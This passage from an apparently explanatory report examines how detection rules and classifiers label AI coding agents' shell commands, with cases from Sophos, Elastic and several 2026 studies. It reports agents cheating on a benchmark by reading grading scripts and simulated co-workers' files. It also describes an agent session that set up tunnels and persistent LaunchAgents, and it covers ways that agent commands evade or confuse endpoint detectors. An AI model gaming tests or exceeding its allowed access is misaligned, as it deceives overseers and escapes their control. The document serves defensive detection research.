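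A fourth example is a rule, more than five years old, meant to catch malicious PowerShell disguised by a particular way of formatting text. Agents now format PowerShell in a similar way, and Sophos has already changed the rule to reduce the resulting false positives.

The study uses the company's own rules, so it doesn't measure how often agents would trigger Sigma rules. It also doesn't give the number of commands, so nobody can calculate a false-positive rate per command from it. The analysts didn't establish intent in every case. For example, Cursor tried to place a script in the Windows Startup folder. The script's name suggested an ordinary application, but the analysts didn't have its contents.

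### A coding agent on a Mac

In one case that Elastic examined in more depth, Claude Code was running on a developer's Mac on 23 July 2026 with an option that reduces permission requests. A shell it had started checked a web address repeatedly until the login page responded, then sent a username and password and fetched a spending summary. The address belonged to a free tunnel service, which gives a program on a private computer a public web address.

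The session also opened a second tunnel through another company. It then installed LaunchAgents, which macOS uses to start programs automatically, to keep the tunnels running. One LaunchAgent ran a check every 60 seconds. Elastic leaves open whether an intruder did this to keep access to the machine or a developer did it to use a private dashboard from elsewhere.

The technique labels are less doubtful. The analysts' labels *Protocol Tunneling*, *Launch Agent* and *Process Discovery* describe what the commands did, whichever explanation is true. Their label *Exfiltration Over Web Service* is harder to apply, because the commands they show fetch a summary, which is exfiltration only if the recipient had no right to the data.

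No single rule covered the whole sequence. One broad rule, which records any program started by an AI tool, fired on routine commands such as `git status` and on a command that reads Claude Code's own login token from the Mac's password store. The product's documentation describes that read as expected behaviour, though out of context it looks like credential theft.

### Two different failures

In the Codex example, a classifier can label the technique correctly and still be wrong about malice. Downloading an installer with `certutil.exe` fits T1105, which covers transferring tools from an external system, even if the installer is the official one. More atomic tests of T1105 would not help a classifier distinguish a legitimate download from a malicious one, because the two differ in purpose and in the source of the file.

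Such overlaps are common in ordinary work. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) counts 153,496 action commands in recorded runs of terminal agents. `chmod`, which changes file permissions, makes up 7.0% of them, and `rm`, which deletes files, makes up 3.0%. ATT&CK has techniques for both actions. If a danger detector treated every command that matched a technique as an attack, these two commands alone could produce thousands of false alarms.

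A command can also break the rules of a task without resembling an attack, even if it only reads a file. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated office work. During development, some agents with shell access cheated by taking answers from the benchmark's published grading scripts, and others by reading the files that defined their simulated co-workers instead of contacting them.

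The other failure is to miss the technique because the command has an unfamiliar form. If Codex had downloaded the installer with three lines of Python, T1105 would fit just as well, but a rule that matches on `certutil.exe` would not detect it. More varied examples could help with this failure, because the behaviour is the same and only the command's wording differs.

*A SoK for SoCs* (2026) tested Sigma rules on reports of what suspicious programs had done in a sandbox, an isolated test machine. The rules found 37 of 254 labelled techniques and wrongly proposed 160 others, for an F1 of 0.16. Language models that read the same reports scored up to 0.72. The study attributes the rules' low score to their reliance on specific event patterns. The researchers also had to convert the reports into the format of Windows logs, which may have prevented some matches. None of the data came from AI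 agents, so the gap between rules and language models may be larger or smaller on agent commands.

The two failures can occur together, as with the old PowerShell rule. If an agent formats text unusually for convenience, "obfuscation" is the wrong technique label, and inferring malice from it is also wrong.

### Compound lines and inline scripts

Transcripts show how agents write commands when nobody asks them to imitate an attack. Mak and colleagues collected shell calls from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A call is all the text an agent submits to the shell at once. The table covers the runs in which the shell was the agents' only tool.

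| | Simulated software company | Banking, consulting and law |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 174 | 480 |
| Calls that combine elements | 94.3% | 96.5% |
| Median commands per call | 4 | 1.5 |
| Median lines of code per call | 2 | 12 |
| Calls that failed | 7.9% | 4.4% |
| Failures followed by a call with the same first command | 76.3% | 55.8% |

The figures of 94.3% and 96.5% are less distinctive than they sound because they include any call with several lines, a pipe (which passes one command's output to the next) or one of several other features. The fifth atomic test for T1087.001 would also qualify, since it has three lines and chooses between two programs. Mak and colleagues didn't apply the same count to atomic tests, so the size of the difference between agent calls and atomic tests is unknown.

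The task also matters. In *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), agents used the shell to explore software projects. One built on Claude Sonnet ran about 1.4 commands per step, and one built on a Mistral model ran about 1.1.

Whether commands run together share a purpose may matter more than how many there are. The lines of an atomic test usually serve one technique, but the Mac session's compound command waited for a server, logged in and retrieved data, so it would need several labels. The evidence that agents mix purposes in this way comes from a handful of examples rather than a count.

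Inline scripts are a better-supported difference. Agents often use a heredoc, shell syntax that places a block of text inside a command, to write a file or pass a program to Python. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* reports that writing files with `cat`, mostly through heredocs, made up 29.2% of action commands, and running Python made up 21.2%. The important words in an inline Python command are in the Python code, so a classifier trained on the names of shell programs learns little from seeing `python3`, which can run a script that does almost anything.

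How often agents use heredocs depends on the model. On the banking, consulting and law tasks, heredocs appeared in 82.7% of GPT-5.5's calls and 16.8% of Opus 4.8's. A dataset of one model's commands would therefore be a poor sample of the other's, even on identical tasks.

An agent can also save a script and reuse it. When Mak and colleagues encouraged this, the median call on those tasks shrank from 12 lines to 5. One script, `extract_text.py`, was used in 254 combinations of task and model. After the first use, the log may contain only the script's name and a file to process, so a classifier would need the earlier command that created the script.

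Some agent actions never reach the shell. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code and OpenCode have separate tools for reading and editing files, while SWE-Agent does most of its work through the shell. One agent might read the Linux password file with `cat /etc/passwd`, which resembles an atomic test, and another might use its file-reading tool, which produces no shell command to classify. The researchers converted the records of agent actions to a common form. They split shell commands at operators such as `&&`, kept each heredoc whole, and sorted the pieces by their first word. Sorting by first word is practical for counting types of work, but it puts every Python script in the same category.

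### Retries and variation

An atomic test runs a fixed set of commands. If it fails, as more than half did for Lupinacci and colleagues, it runs no alternative commands. An agent receives the error message and can respond to it. In the office tasks, the call after a failure usually began with the same command as the failed call. This doesn't prove that the agent was correcting its mistake, because two Python scripts in a row may have nothing else in common.

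Error rates also varied, from about 2% for the agents exploring software projects to 4.4% and 7.9% in the office tasks. The evidence on agents that attack machines comes from a few small experiments. In *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026), a model with 8 billion parameters attacked a deliberately vulnerable machine. It invented commands and used options that the programs didn't support. Stronger models probably do so less often. In the only scenario that *ATLAS* presents in detail, the agent ran `sudo id` to check its privileges when it already had enough information to raise them.

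Codex's retries with `certutil.exe` would give a dataset several nearly identical examples of one download. Like near copies in Atomic Red Team, these need to go either all in the training set or all in the test set. A labeller also has to decide whether a command that a rule blocked still counts as an example of the attempted technique.

The evidence is weakest for variation between runs. An atomic test contains the same text every time unless the user changes its arguments, while a language model can produce different commands for the same task. However, the differences in heredoc use are between models, and the Codex variations come from one incident. To measure this variation, an experimenter would have to give the same model the same task many times and compare the commands.

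### Traces of the model and its software

Agents' commands also contain clues about what produced them. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, November 2026) tries to identify both the model behind an attack and its harness, the software that runs the model's commands and returns the results.

Researchers built decoy services that offered fake credentials. To get them, an attacking agent had to state which model it was and, on two of the decoys, write short texts such as a plan for a change to the system. Using both the stated names and the writing, the researchers correctly identified which of 15 models was attacking in 90% to 92% of runs, mostly because agents gave their real names. Writing style alone identified the model in 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on the other, compared with about 7% for guessing.

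Those results concern English text. A third decoy recorded shell commands, but Pasquini and colleagues haven't yet tried to identify models from them. They describe an earlier study, *Trace*, which identified the model family from an attacking agent's shell commands in 98% of sessions. *Trace* tested seven models, each from a different family, in a single attack scenario, and its training and test sessions were of the same kind. The result is good evidence that shell commands can contain traces of the model that wrote them, but not that the method would work equally well on other tasks.

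One decoy identified which of four harnesses an agent was running in, and was right in 92% of runs. It delayed its answer for 150 seconds and recorded when the harness timed out. It also recorded whether several requests arrived together or one at a time. Some harnesses hide the middle of a password or token before the model receives it, so the decoy also leaked three credentials. If the agent then used a shortened credential, the way it had been shortened showed which harness was running.

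These traces are another possible source of leakage. If all the attacks in a dataset came from one model and all the ordinary work from another, a classifier could learn to tell the models apart. All the agent-written commands in the test of CARE came from one model, so they can't show whether a checker works equally well on commands from other models. Parallel requests can also appear in a log in a different order from the one the agent intended, which complicates any label based on the sequence.

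Holding back one harness from training does not remove the risk. When Pasquini and colleagues did this, the accuracy of their writing-style classifier fell only from 45% to 41% on one decoy and from 54% to 51% on the other. The style seems to come mainly from the model, so an experimenter should also hold back whole models.

### Finding agents in endpoint logs

Anyone building a dataset from a company's logs must first work out which commands came from agents. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test detectors on a Windows machine with 12 small synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, and show why behaviour alone may not be enough to identify agents' commands.

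Three of the harmless programs were "behavioural twins" of agents. They used the same kind of script, shell and connection pattern, but contacted an ordinary web service instead of a language model. Two simple rules checked whether a program had a web connection and had started a shell. Both rules flagged all three twins and the installation of a software package.

Canale and Soulis give a short proof that this is unavoidable. They divide what a program leaves behind into its behaviour, β, and the names of the software and services involved, ι. If an agent *a* and an ordinary program *b* have the same behaviour, then any detector *f* that uses only behaviour gives both the same answer:

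β(*a*) = β(*b*) implies *f*(β(*a*)) = *f*(β(*b*))

The argument also applies to detecting dangerous commands. If a user approved a command in one session and forbade it in another, a classifier that receives only the command's text must classify it the same way both times.

Their own detector also uses the identity of the remote service. It flagged none of the nine harmless workloads and detected each agent in most of that agent's runs. These results somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy, because the researchers had corrected it after errors on some of the same cases and scanned most agents seconds after the agents started. In a separate test, an agent that connected only intermittently appeared in 15 of 40 scans. The detector also missed an agent running in the Linux environment inside Windows, whose programs don't appear in the Windows process list. Logs of Windows program starts,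 which many Sigma rules require, could also miss such an agent's commands.

The synthetic agents ran prepared scripts, so the study is not evidence about how real agents phrase their commands.

### One harmless action in two forms

The following pair is an invented illustration. Both commands find out the current user's name on Windows, which fits T1033. An atomic test might do it like this:

```
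cmd.exe /C whoami
```

An agent trying to find out why a program can't write to a folder named `build` might submit this to Git Bash:

```
cd /c/work/shop && ls -ld build; python - <<'EOF'
import getpass, os
print(getpass.getuser(), os.access("build", os.W_OK))
EOF
```

The agent's version goes to the project folder and displays the permissions of `build`. The Python script then prints the user's name and checks whether that user can write there. The table gives each kind of classifier's probable answer, inferred from its design rather than from a test.

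| Classifier | Atomic form | Agent form |
|---|---|---|
| Word-based, trained on atomic tests | Uses `whoami` and answers T1033 | Has no `whoami` to use, and may answer *File and Directory Discovery* because of `ls` |
| Roth's 2018 Sigma rule for `whoami` | Matches, because `whoami.exe` starts | Doesn't match, because `whoami.exe` never starts |
| Language model | Uses `whoami` and answers T1033 | Can use `getpass.getuser()` to answer T1033, perhaps with other techniques |

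The language model has an advantage only if it receives the script. A log of program starts may show the Python process as `python -`, because the script reaches Python through standard input rather than on the command line. The shell's log entry may still contain the script if the agent's software passed the whole text to the shell when starting it. Otherwise, only the agent's transcript would contain it.

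Adding this example to the training data would help the word-based classifier recognize `getuser`, but an agent could get the username from an environment variable or another Python function instead. Extending the Sigma rule to cover the example would make it match many ordinary scripts too. Neither change would show whether the agent had a good reason to look up the username.

### The missing direct test

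No published experiment appears to have trained a command classifier on Atomic Red Team, Sigma rules or ATT&CK's procedure examples and then scored it on transcripts of agents doing real work. Lupinacci and colleagues used Atomic Red Team tests to score existing language models, so both the commands and the correct answers came from Atomic Red Team. Sophos and Elastic observed real agents, but they applied their own detection rules and didn't label the commands that no rule matched. Their reports include examples of false alarms but can't be used to count the techniques the rules missed.
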